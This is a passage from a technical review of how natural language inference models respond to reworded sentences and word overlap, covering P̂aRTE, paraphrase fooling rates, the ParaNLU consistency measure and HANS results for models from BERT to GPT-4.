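Verma and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and prompted GPT-3 without examples. The two simplest models, a bag-of-words model that ignores word order and a BiLSTM, did little better than chance.

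| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Flip rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.99% | 54.70% | 15.27% | 82 | 90 |
| BiLSTM | 51.59% | 51.24% | 16.69% | 96 | 92 |
| BERT | 72.11% | 72.55% | 9.50% | 51 | 56 |
| RoBERTa | 83.83% | 82.59% | 7.99% | 52 | 38 |
| GPT-3 | 80.90% | 79.12% | 10.12% | 67 | 47 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others, because with two labels every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. RoBERTa flipped on 90 pairs and ended up with 14 fewer right answers, so 52 flips were from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. BERT flipped on 107 pairs but became slightly more accurate, so comparing accuracies alone would not reveal those flips.

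Verma and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but changed its prediction more often (114 times against 107), so a more accurate model may not be more robust. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, though.

The models changed their labels much more often on pairs they had originally got wrong. RoBERTa did so on 20.9% of these pairs, compared with 5.5% of the pairs it had labelled correctly. A likely reason is that a model is more often wrong when its scores for the labels are close, and a small change in wording can then change which label scores higher. Whether the correct label was entailment or non-entailment made no clear difference.

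Flips were also more common when both sentences had changed. RoBERTa flipped on 15 of those 122 pairs, or 12.3%, compared with 7.5% when only one sentence was new. Two independent changes, each with a 7.5% chance of flipping the label, would produce a different final label about 14% of the time, so the higher rate needs no special explanation.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the three stronger models are robust on the great majority of pairs, with room for improvement. That seems fair, but merging contradiction and neutral may make the models look steadier than they are, because P̂aRTE would record no change if a rewording changed a model's prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction".

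### Letting the tested model check the rewordings

Arakelyan and colleagues kept all three labels. They tested six models fine-tuned on MNLI: BART-large, its smaller copy DistilBART, RoBERTa-large and three sizes of DeBERTa. For each model, they used only the pairs it had labelled correctly. The language model Flan-T5-XL then rephrased each hypothesis until there were five versions that the tested model treated as equivalent to the original.

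Write M(a, b) for the tested model's label when *a* is the premise and *b* the hypothesis. A rewording *h′* of the hypothesis *h* passes if

M(h, h′) = M(h′, h) = entailment.

A model that treats a hypothesis *h* and its paraphrase *h′* as equivalent should give them the same label for any premise *p*. Suppose it labels *p* as entailing *h* and *h* as entailing *h′*, but *p* as neutral towards *h′*. These three labels can't all be right, whatever the sentences mean, so the test can expose an inconsistency even if the paraphrase is poor.

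The argument is slightly weaker for real NLI data because its labels are looser than logical entailment. Small doubts about two steps can add up to a larger doubt about the conclusion, so a model could reasonably predict entailment for both steps but assign it a lower probability for the conclusion.

Two annotators judged 99% of a sample of 100 paraphrases to be equivalent to the originals, but the changes were very small. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face". On MNLI, the original hypotheses averaged about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 13 of these also appeared in the rewording. That gives a Jaccard index of roughly 0.87, so P̂aRTE's filter would have discarded the typical rewording as too similar.

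### What the fooling rates count

Arakelyan and colleagues report two "fooling rates". The relaxed rate is the share of correctly answered pairs for which at least one of the five rewordings changes the model's label. The strict rate is meant to capture more drastic changes, so for entailment and contradiction pairs it counts only a switch from one to the other. Neutral has no opposite, so for neutral pairs it counts any change.

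The printed formula for the relaxed rate doesn't match this description. Its indicator equals 1 when the old and new labels differ, but the formula counts the pairs with at least one rewording for which the indicator is *not* 1. Read literally, it would give a perfectly consistent model a fooling rate of 100%. The intended meaning is clear from the surrounding text, and only that meaning fits the values of around 12% for good models. Arakelyan (2024) reprints the formula unchanged in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study.

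These are the rates on MNLI, averaged over the six models:

| Original label | Relaxed rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Neutral | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Contradiction | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| All | 12.9% | 6.6% |

Among entailment and contradiction pairs, only about a quarter of the label changes were reversals, meaning changes to the logically opposite label. If the three labels were equally common, reversals occurred in about 2% of all pairs. Arakelyan and colleagues divide 6.6 by 12.9 and conclude that more than half of the changes were reversals, but the table doesn't support this because most of the strict total comes from neutral pairs, which have no opposite label.

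On datasets the models hadn't trained on, the average relaxed rate was 23.7%. It was 16.5% on SNLI and between 41% and 49% on the three rounds of the deliberately difficult ANLI. The average weights each dataset by its full size, but the models were tested only on rewordings of pairs they had answered correctly. Weighting by the number of those pairs instead gives about 20%. The high ANLI rates are also less meaningful than they seem, because the models averaged only 32% to 33% accuracy in the last two rounds. That is about chance for three labels, so many of the "correct" answers were probably lucky guesses.

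### Five chances to fail

A relaxed rate rises with the number of rewordings, because each one gives the model another chance to change its answer. From a rate of 12.9% with five rewordings, we can only work out that a single rewording changes the label in between 2.6% and 12.9% of pairs. The lower figure applies if exactly one of the five causes a flip each time, and the higher one if all five do. If each rewording had the same independent chance *q* of causing a flip, then

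1 − (1 − q)⁵ = 0.129,

which gives a *q* of about 2.7%. With ten rewordings instead of five, the same model would have a fooling rate of about 24%.

The 12.9% is therefore not a drop in accuracy, although Arakelyan and colleagues describe it as a performance degradation. Accuracy on one randomly chosen rewording would probably fall by less. The design also excludes every pair that a model had got wrong, so it can't measure improvements, which made up 38 of RoBERTa's 90 flips on P̂aRTE. The fairest comparison uses only pairs that RoBERTa had got right. It flipped on 5.5% of these in P̂aRTE, and its 11.6% on MNLI implies a flip rate of 2.3% to 11.6% per rewording. The two results are compatible, even though the sentences and labels differ.

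Using the tested model as the checker also makes it hard to compare models. A model that accepts loose paraphrases gets a harder test than one that accepts only near-copies. DistilBART's rate on MNLI was 16.8% and BART-large's was 12.4%. Arakelyan and colleagues attribute the gap to knowledge lost when DistilBART was made from BART, but the two models were tested on different rewordings of different sets of pairs. The check may also hide each model's worst failures, since it removes any rewording the model didn't recognise as equivalent.

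The results on confidence are easier to accept. When a rewording changed the label, the model's probabilities were spread more evenly over the three labels than for the original pair. This fits the pattern on P̂aRTE, where the answers more likely to be doubtful were also less stable.

### Measuring consistency within a group

Srikanth and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's performance depends on the wording the problem's writer happened to choose. An ordinary test set can't show this because it has only one wording per problem. A model with 80% accuracy might fail a fifth of the problems however they are worded, or it might solve every problem in most wordings but not all.

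The researchers therefore collect a group of paraphrases for each problem. Let θ be the model's accuracy within a group. If we draw two wordings at random from the group, the chance that both answers are right is θ², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². Paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the sum of the two, averaged over all groups (E stands for the average):

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²].

Since θ² + (1 − θ)² = 1 − 2θ + 2θ² = 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), this becomes

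P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

The following models all have an accuracy of 80%:

| Results by group | E[θ(1 − θ)] | P_C |
|---|---|---|
| All right in 80% of groups, all wrong in 20% | 0 | 1.00 |
| All right in half of the groups, 60% right in the other half | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 80% right in every group | 0.16 | 0.68 |

The lowest P_C a model can have depends on its accuracy *A* and equals 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*). This minimum is 0.58 at 70% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.82 at 90%. A P_C of 0.82 is therefore decent for a model with 70% accuracy but the worst possible result for one with 90%.

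To allow for this, Srikanth and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in correctness is due to wording:

share due to wording = E[θ(1 − θ)] / (A(1 − A)) = (1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A)).

The share is 0% if wording never matters and 100% if every group has the same accuracy. The shares in the table are 0%, 75% and 100%.

The formula overstates a model's consistency when groups are small, because it allows the same wording to be drawn twice, which always counts as agreement. In a group of two wordings with one right answer and one wrong one, the formula gives 0.5, although the two answers never match. With about eight wordings per group, correcting for this would only lower a P_C of 0.90 to about 0.89.

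With two labels and one rewording per pair, P_C for the original and its rewording is one minus the flip rate, provided the two wordings compared are always different. RoBERTa's flip rate of 7.99% on P̂aRTE is then a consistency of 92%. *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) uses the same calculation for label-preserving changes to NLI problems about clinical trials. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), the organisers' paper, lists paraphrase among these changes and explains that the organisers left the changes out of the training data so that models couldn't learn the patterns.

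With three labels, P_C can overstate a model's consistency, because two wrong answers may differ. Suppose the right label for a group of five wordings is entailment, and a model answers "neutral" to three and "contradiction" to two. All five answers are wrong, so θ is 0 and P_C is 1. The chance that two wordings drawn at random with replacement receive the same label is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A tester using ordinary NLI labels should report this probability too.

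### ParaNLU

Srikanth and colleagues applied P_C to two tasks that avoid this problem because they have only two answers. In defeasible NLI, a model is given a premise, a hypothesis and an update, and decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a woman is bowling and the hypothesis is that she gets a strike, the update that her ball went into the gutter first makes the hypothesis less likely. In abductive NLI, a model is given the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between.

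Their dataset, ParaNLU, has 1,000 problems, 250 from abductive NLI and 250 from each of three sources of defeasible NLI. Crowdworkers read the whole problem, then reworded the update or the two explanations. One of the researchers checked every rewording, leaving 7,782 reworded problems. On a sample of 100, four checkers agreed well on which rewordings were valid (kappa 0.81).

A rewording was valid if it kept the label, fit the rest of the problem and described the same kind of situation, even if it was not equivalent to the original. In one problem, a man stands at a grocery checkout, the hypothesis is that he is smiling and the update is "The man got a discount". The researchers accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon", which adds two facts but is just as good a reason to smile. In another, the hypothesis is that it's okay to cancel a job interview. Being too lazy to get out of bed can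 be reworded as lacking the motivation to leave it, but not as feeling too sick to get up, which is a much better reason to cancel.

This standard suits tasks about likelihood but would often fail in ordinary NLI, where "The man got money off" entails "The man got a discount" but is neutral towards "The man saved 10% with a coupon". Srikanth and colleagues criticise Arakelyan and colleagues' two-way entailment check as too strict to allow the harder paraphrases. But when the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, strict equivalence is the simplest way to guarantee that the label stays the same. A better objection to the check is that the tested model itself judges whether the sentences are equivalent.

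### Results on ParaNLU

The researchers chose problems to cover every level of RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer, so the sample has more problems that are hard for RoBERTa than usual. The accuracies and consistencies below are the researchers' corrected figures, which weight each level by how often it normally occurs. The share due to wording follows from the formula above.

| Model | Defeasible (SNLI part): accuracy | P_C | Share due to wording | Abductive: accuracy | P_C | Share due to wording |
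|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% | 52.4% | 100% | 0% |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% | 51.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% | 77.3% | 79.7% | 58% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 42% |

RoBERTa was the most accurate model in both columns, with a consistency (P_C) of 86% to 92% across all four sources. Although these scores make it look fairly reliable, wording accounted for more than a third of the variation in whether it was right.

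The two simplest models are perfectly consistent on abductive NLI but barely more accurate than chance, so their consistency is no evidence that they handle paraphrase well. The same caution applies to GPT-3 Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. Srikanth and colleagues call its consistency on defeasible NLI competitive with RoBERTa's, but its accuracy there was only 51% to 53%. A model that nearly always gives the same answer would produce similar figures.

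DeBERTa's apparent disadvantage is also uncertain. It scored 91.2% on the full test set of the SNLI part, compared with RoBERTa's 86.7%. The ParaNLU problems were selected based on RoBERTa's confidence, and the correction may not fully undo the effect of that selection on other models.

Srikanth and colleagues had two language models write another 7,295 valid rewordings without seeing the rest of each problem. RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human rewordings for three of the four data sources. The human rewordings differed more from the originals in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, which may explain the result. A suite built only from automatic paraphrases could therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

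Srikanth and colleagues then compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens of general text. Accuracy and consistency both rose with each increase in pretraining text, and consistency rose fastest before 100 million tokens. Adding fine-tuning examples, however, lowered consistency. With 5% or less of the examples, the model gave every problem the same answer, so it was consistent but right only half the time. As it learned to tell the problems apart, its answers also began to vary with the wording.

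Losing a shortcut can't be the only reason RoBERTa's predictions flip, because it was less consistent on problems that probably had no shortcut to lose. The researchers trained a model on the updates alone and separated the problems it got right, which probably contain a shortcut, from those it got wrong. On the SNLI part, RoBERTa's consistency was 91.4% for the first group and 84.0% for the second.

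### Newer models

Few paraphrase results on ordinary NLI are available for models released in 2025 and 2026. *MERGE* (2025) tests NLI models by replacing small expressions instead of rewriting whole sentences. Much of the other recent evidence comes from older models or different tasks.

The three older models that Cho and colleagues tested failed 17% of the paraphrase tests, but that figure pools NLI with three other tasks. The software rewords the premise, the hypothesis and both together where possible, so a single NLI pair can produce three tests. In *LLMORPH*, a later account of the software, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report a false-alarm rate between 0% and 70%, depending on the rule and the task. Because that range is so wide, the 17% failure rate is weak evidence about NLI until someone has read the failing pairs.

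Prompted models can also fail a test by chance. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times, including tests of rules other than paraphrase, and only 62% failed in more than half of the ten runs. Rerunning tests helps to identify chance failures but not faulty rewordings. Among the failures that people had checked, 46% of those caused by a faulty rewording recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine ones.

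For question answering, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but there was a clear net loss, unlike on P̂aRTE. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or some rewordings may have dropped necessary information. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were usually more consistent on reworded multiple-choice questions, though gaps remained. It also found that training on paraphrases could make small models as consistent as much larger ones.

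*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) sorted answers to questions about common misconceptions into three categories. For GPT-4.1, rewording changed the share of answers in each category by at most 2.6 points. This is a weak test of consistency, since answers that switch between categories in opposite directions cancel out. The study also took the most common result over several paraphrases, which hides any single rewording that changed the answer.

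*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested the newest models, comparing their yes-or-no verdicts on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to show progress, because a model with RoBERTa's 8% flip rate on P̂aRTE would also get nine or ten matches about four times out of five.

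## Word overlap between premise and hypothesis

Models trained on SNLI or MNLI can learn the shortcut of predicting entailment when the premise and hypothesis share words. To check for this, testers either add shared words to a pair without changing its correct label and see whether the model's answer changes, or write pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, so that the label depends only on how the words are arranged. HANS, the best-known test set on word overlap, consists entirely of pairs of the second kind.

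### Adding the same clause to both sentences

The premise "A man is sleeping on the sofa" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A man is tired", because people also fall asleep out of boredom or habit. Three of the hypothesis's four words occur in the premise, so the overlap is 0.75. If a tester adds "and the shop opens at nine" to both sentences, the premise contains nine of the hypothesis's ten words, and the overlap rises to 0.9. The pair is still neutral, since the shop's opening time has nothing to do with whether the man is tired.

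In general, if a hypothesis has *n* words and shares *s* of them with the premise, adding the same *k* new words to both sentences changes the overlap from *s*/*n* to

(s + k) / (n + k).

A longer clause brings the overlap closer to 1 but never all the way, because "tired" is still missing from the premise.

Whether the label survives depends on what it was. Call the premise *p*, the hypothesis *h* and the clause *c*:

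- Entailment always survives. If "*p* and *c*" is true, then *p* is true, so *h* is true, and *c* is true as well.
- Contradiction always survives. If *p* is true, then *h* is false, and so is "*h* and *c*".
- Neutral survives only if *c* leaves the truth of *h* open. Adding "and he has been awake for two days" would more or less settle that the man is tired.

A clause added to both the premise and the hypothesis doesn't have to be a tautology, because the premise states it too. The 2018 test named "word overlap" adds a tautology to the hypothesis alone, which lowers the overlap. The added clause must stay outside any negation. In "It is not true that the man is tired and the shop opens at nine", the "not" may apply to both halves, so adding the clause as a separate sentence is safer than joining it with "and".

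A model that relies on overlap should move towards "entailment" after the addition, so the tester needs to record the direction of each flip as well as the flip rate. Sometimes the move will correct an error. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although they share no words. Adding the clause about the shop raises their overlap from 0 to 0.67, and a model that had wrongly rejected the pair might now accept it.

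The extra words alone can also flip the model's prediction. As a control, the tester can add the clause to the premise only, which makes the premise longer but leaves the overlap and the label unchanged. If predictions flip just as often, overlap probably isn't the reason.

### How HANS works

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models follow three heuristics, or rules of thumb:

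| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

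The heuristics are nested, because a grammatical unit such as "the artist slept" is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of the premise's own words. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore fail all three examples, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic will fail just the last. To separate the cases, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no lexical overlap hypothesis is an unbroken run and that no subsequence hypothesis is a grammatical unit. "The actor danced" is a subsequence example because "the actor" belongs with "near", not with "danced".

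Each heuristic has ten templates and gives the right answer for five of them. With 1,000 examples per template, HANS has 30,000 examples, half of them entailment and half non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, so an overall score means little without separate scores for the two halves.

McCoy and colleagues restricted their word lists to nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. Otherwise, a template could pair "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without using the premise. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can't fairly be expected to get this right if its training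 data only includes "believed" with a noun as its object.

HANS merges the neutral and contradiction labels into "non-entailment" because its examples could often take either one. Given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is neutral because the actor may also have helped the judge. But a reader who takes both sentences to describe one event would call it a contradiction. The models still choose among three labels, and the scorer counts either "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

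This rule could matter when a model is uncertain. If it gives entailment a probability of 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, its top label is entailment, even though the two non-entailment labels total 60%. McCoy and colleagues tried adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities together and found little difference, because the models almost always gave one label a probability above 50%.

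HANS is fairly hard for people. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%, but 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded another 105 who got a control question wrong. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they were not accepting every hypothesis whose words appeared in the premise.

A few labels are also debatable. HANS labels "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" as entailing "The actor slept". That is the natural reading, but "before" doesn't guarantee that the event it introduces happened, as in "She caught the vase before it hit the floor".

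### Why MNLI encourages the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training examples to which each heuristic applies. Because the heuristics are nested, each row includes the ones below it:

| Heuristic | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

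The 261 counterexamples make up about one in 1,500 of MNLI's training pairs. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 examples that might train the model not to rely on overlap.

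Subtracting each row from the one above shows that MNLI's counterexamples are unevenly distributed. The hypothesis rearranges the premise's words in 189 of them, is a grammatical unit of the premise in 58, and is an unbroken run of the premise's words that doesn't form a unit in only 14. The scarcity of this last type might be one reason BERT did worst on the subsequence part of HANS, though those sentences may also be harder in themselves.

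Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the pairs with full overlap, keeping the three labels separate, and got almost the same totals: 2,139 entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction. They also trained a Llama 2 model on an extreme version of the bias, in which every entailed hypothesis had full overlap and no other hypothesis did. Its accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap examples dropped towards zero, so a strong enough association in the training data can produce the failure.

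The 2,158 supporting examples may not be the whole explanation. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested BERT on HANS before any NLI training by having it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. It scored 57.5% on entailment and 53.1% on non-entailment. After training on fewer than a hundred examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. A sample that small often contains no pair with full overlap, so BERT may have generalised from pairs that shared many words but not all of them. It was still only 47% accurate on MNLI, however, so it may instead have just started to answer "entailment" too often.

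### The first results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. BERT was the strongest of the four and the only one also trained on a large amount of general text.

| Model | MNLI | Entailment: lexical / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailment: lexical / subsequence / constituent |
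|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

Nine of the twelve non-entailment scores are below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. DAM could hardly have done better on some templates because it doesn't represent word order, so it can't distinguish "The senators mentioned the artist" from "The artist mentioned the senators". The other models had the necessary information but mostly didn't use it.

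BERT's averages conceal large differences between templates:

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
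| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |

BERT's 39% score on sentences with "and" overstates what it had learned. On a similar template in which the hypothesis does follow ("The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", "The secretaries saw the actors"), it scored 77%, its lowest result on any entailment template. It therefore rejected 23% of the hypotheses that followed, compared with 39% of those that did not. Much of its apparent success came from rejecting hypotheses slightly more often when "and" was present, whether or not they followed.

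Half the time, BERT also correctly treated a clause introduced by "if" or "unless" as possibly false, but it never treated the rest of the sentence as depending on that clause. It may have learned something about the words "if" and "unless" without learning how conditionals work.

### When the sentences share few words

Every HANS pair has full overlap, so a tester can't tell from HANS alone whether a model answers "entailment" because of the overlap or because of something else about these short, similar sentences. Finding out requires pairs with less overlap.

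Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the whole of SNLI, divided into seven bands by overlap. Each figure is an average over three training runs:

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
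| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The top row confirms the HANS finding on human-written sentences. The model tends to predict entailment wrongly when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This error almost disappears when at least one word is missing from the premise, such as "women" in a pair about two men and two women in wheelchairs. In another pair, a young lady is hugging an old man in the premise, and a young man is hugging an old man in the hypothesis. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so the model can detect the mismatch only from how the words are arranged.

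At low overlap, towards the bottom of the table, the models make the opposite error and reject hypotheses that do follow from the premise. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. BERT missed almost half of the entailments in the band just above zero overlap. In one low-overlap example from SNLI, the premise has several young people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis describes youthful human beings around a flat surface with a card game. The reverse bias is less severe than the failure at full overlap but affects far more of SNLI, where only about 3% of hypotheses have full overlap.

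Some of the drop may be due to real difficulty. An entailment with no shared words usually depends on synonyms or general knowledge, and Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI's unusual examples include some noise. But the result favours the explanation that low overlap itself pushes models towards "neutral" and so caused errors on the 2018 "word overlap" test, because the models were still biased against predicting entailment on the SNLI pairs, which contain no odd extra clause.

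No study seems to have published results for a clause added to both sentences, but the bands give a rough idea of what to expect. Raising the overlap from 0.75 to 0.9 moves a pair up one band, where BERT's non-entailment accuracy is only three points lower and RoBERTa's is eight points higher. A tester who tried only neutral pairs like the one about the tired man might find no effect. For entailed pairs that initially share no words, a rise to 0.67 corresponds to a gain of 24 points for BERT. The bands contain different sentences, though, so comparing them can't establish that overlap is the cause. Adding a clause to both sentences would be a better experiment because the rest of the pair stays the same.

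### Suites that test only one side

A suite on word overlap needs four kinds of pair. With the premise "The nurse who helped the pilot is asleep", they could look like this:

| Hypothesis | Overlap | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse is asleep. | full | entailment |
| The pilot is asleep. | full | non-entailment |
| Someone sleeps. | none | entailment |
| Someone sings. | none | non-entailment |

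A model that relies on word overlap alone correctly labels entailed pairs with high overlap and non-entailed pairs with low overlap. If a suite had only non-entailed pairs with high overlap, a model that always answered "non-entailment" would get full marks. HANS also has entailed pairs with high overlap, so it would catch that model. It has no entailed pairs with low overlap, so it can't detect a model that rejects true conclusions worded differently from the premise. This gap affects how researchers judge improvements, because Rajaee and colleagues found that training methods that raised HANS scores barely changed this low-overlap error.

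A prompted model can also score higher on HANS simply by answering "entailment" less often. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o each sentence together with a graph of its meaning, showing who did what to whom. The model's accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. Min and colleagues concluded that the graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which led the model to reject more hypotheses. This helps on HANS because its sentence pairs look deceptively alike, but it hurts on ordinary pairs.

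In *SEA-NLI*, a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach. They had GPT-5.2 write the pairs and forbade it to make an entailed hypothesis share many words with its premise. In English, the average performance of 17 models was 13.2% lower on the hard part, which has especially low overlap, than on the normal part. In the regional languages, it was 11.6% lower. The hard part also demands more cultural knowledge, and both parts exclude pairs that two simpler models had labelled correctly, so the drop can't be attributed to overlap alone.

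Better evidence about prompted models comes from data on metaphor. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) replaced metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases. Accuracy usually fell for the three largest models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, though it should have risen if metaphor were the main difficulty. It fell by 5 to 8 points on IMPLI, where most of the original pairs differ by little more than the metaphor, and by 2 or 3 points on Meta4XNLI, which wasn't built by swapping words. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect these models more than metaphor does. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, so some of the drop may come from paraphrases that no longer fit the label.

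### Larger fine-tuned models

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. These are medians of six runs, after six passes through the training data:

| Model | MNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
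| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.0% |

RoBERTa-large had practically solved this part of the test. The four models' scores are within five points of each other on MNLI but differ by up to 43 points on HANS, so the MNLI score was a poor predictor of the difference.

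Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap between the entailment and non-entailment scores. For BERT-base, the gap shrank from 93.7 points after one pass to 18.5 after six, but the average of the two scores rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%. The model had become less likely to answer "entailment" without getting much better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed examples. For RoBERTa-large, the gap shrank because the model got better at recognising non-entailed examples.

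Model size seems to help only beyond a certain point. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT did better on HANS than the base versions, but that going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium made no difference. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) showed that scores can also vary widely between training runs of the same model.

Good results on the lexical overlap part of HANS may not extend to the rest of it. Rajaee and colleagues' RoBERTa-base, trained for three epochs, averaged 98.5% on entailment examples and 48.2% on non-entailment examples across all three parts.

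Recent papers still test BERT-base, and it still relies on overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model edit MNLI pairs to remove possible shortcuts without changing the label. The shifts in BERT's predictions confirmed that it used lexical overlap. Min and colleagues give an overall HANS accuracy of 52% for their version of BERT-base and add that it answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the examples. Those two numbers are enough to work out the split. Let *A* be the accuracy and *f* the share of "entailment" answers. Since half of HANS is entailment,

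accuracy on entailment = A + f − 0.5

accuracy on non-entailment = A − f + 0.5.

This gives about 97% and 7%. The original result has therefore held up well, but it concerns a model from 2018.

### Prompted models

The most detailed HANS scores for prompted models come from the 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues that also tested added clauses. Each cell gives accuracy on entailment first and non-entailment second, with no worked examples in the prompt:

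| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |

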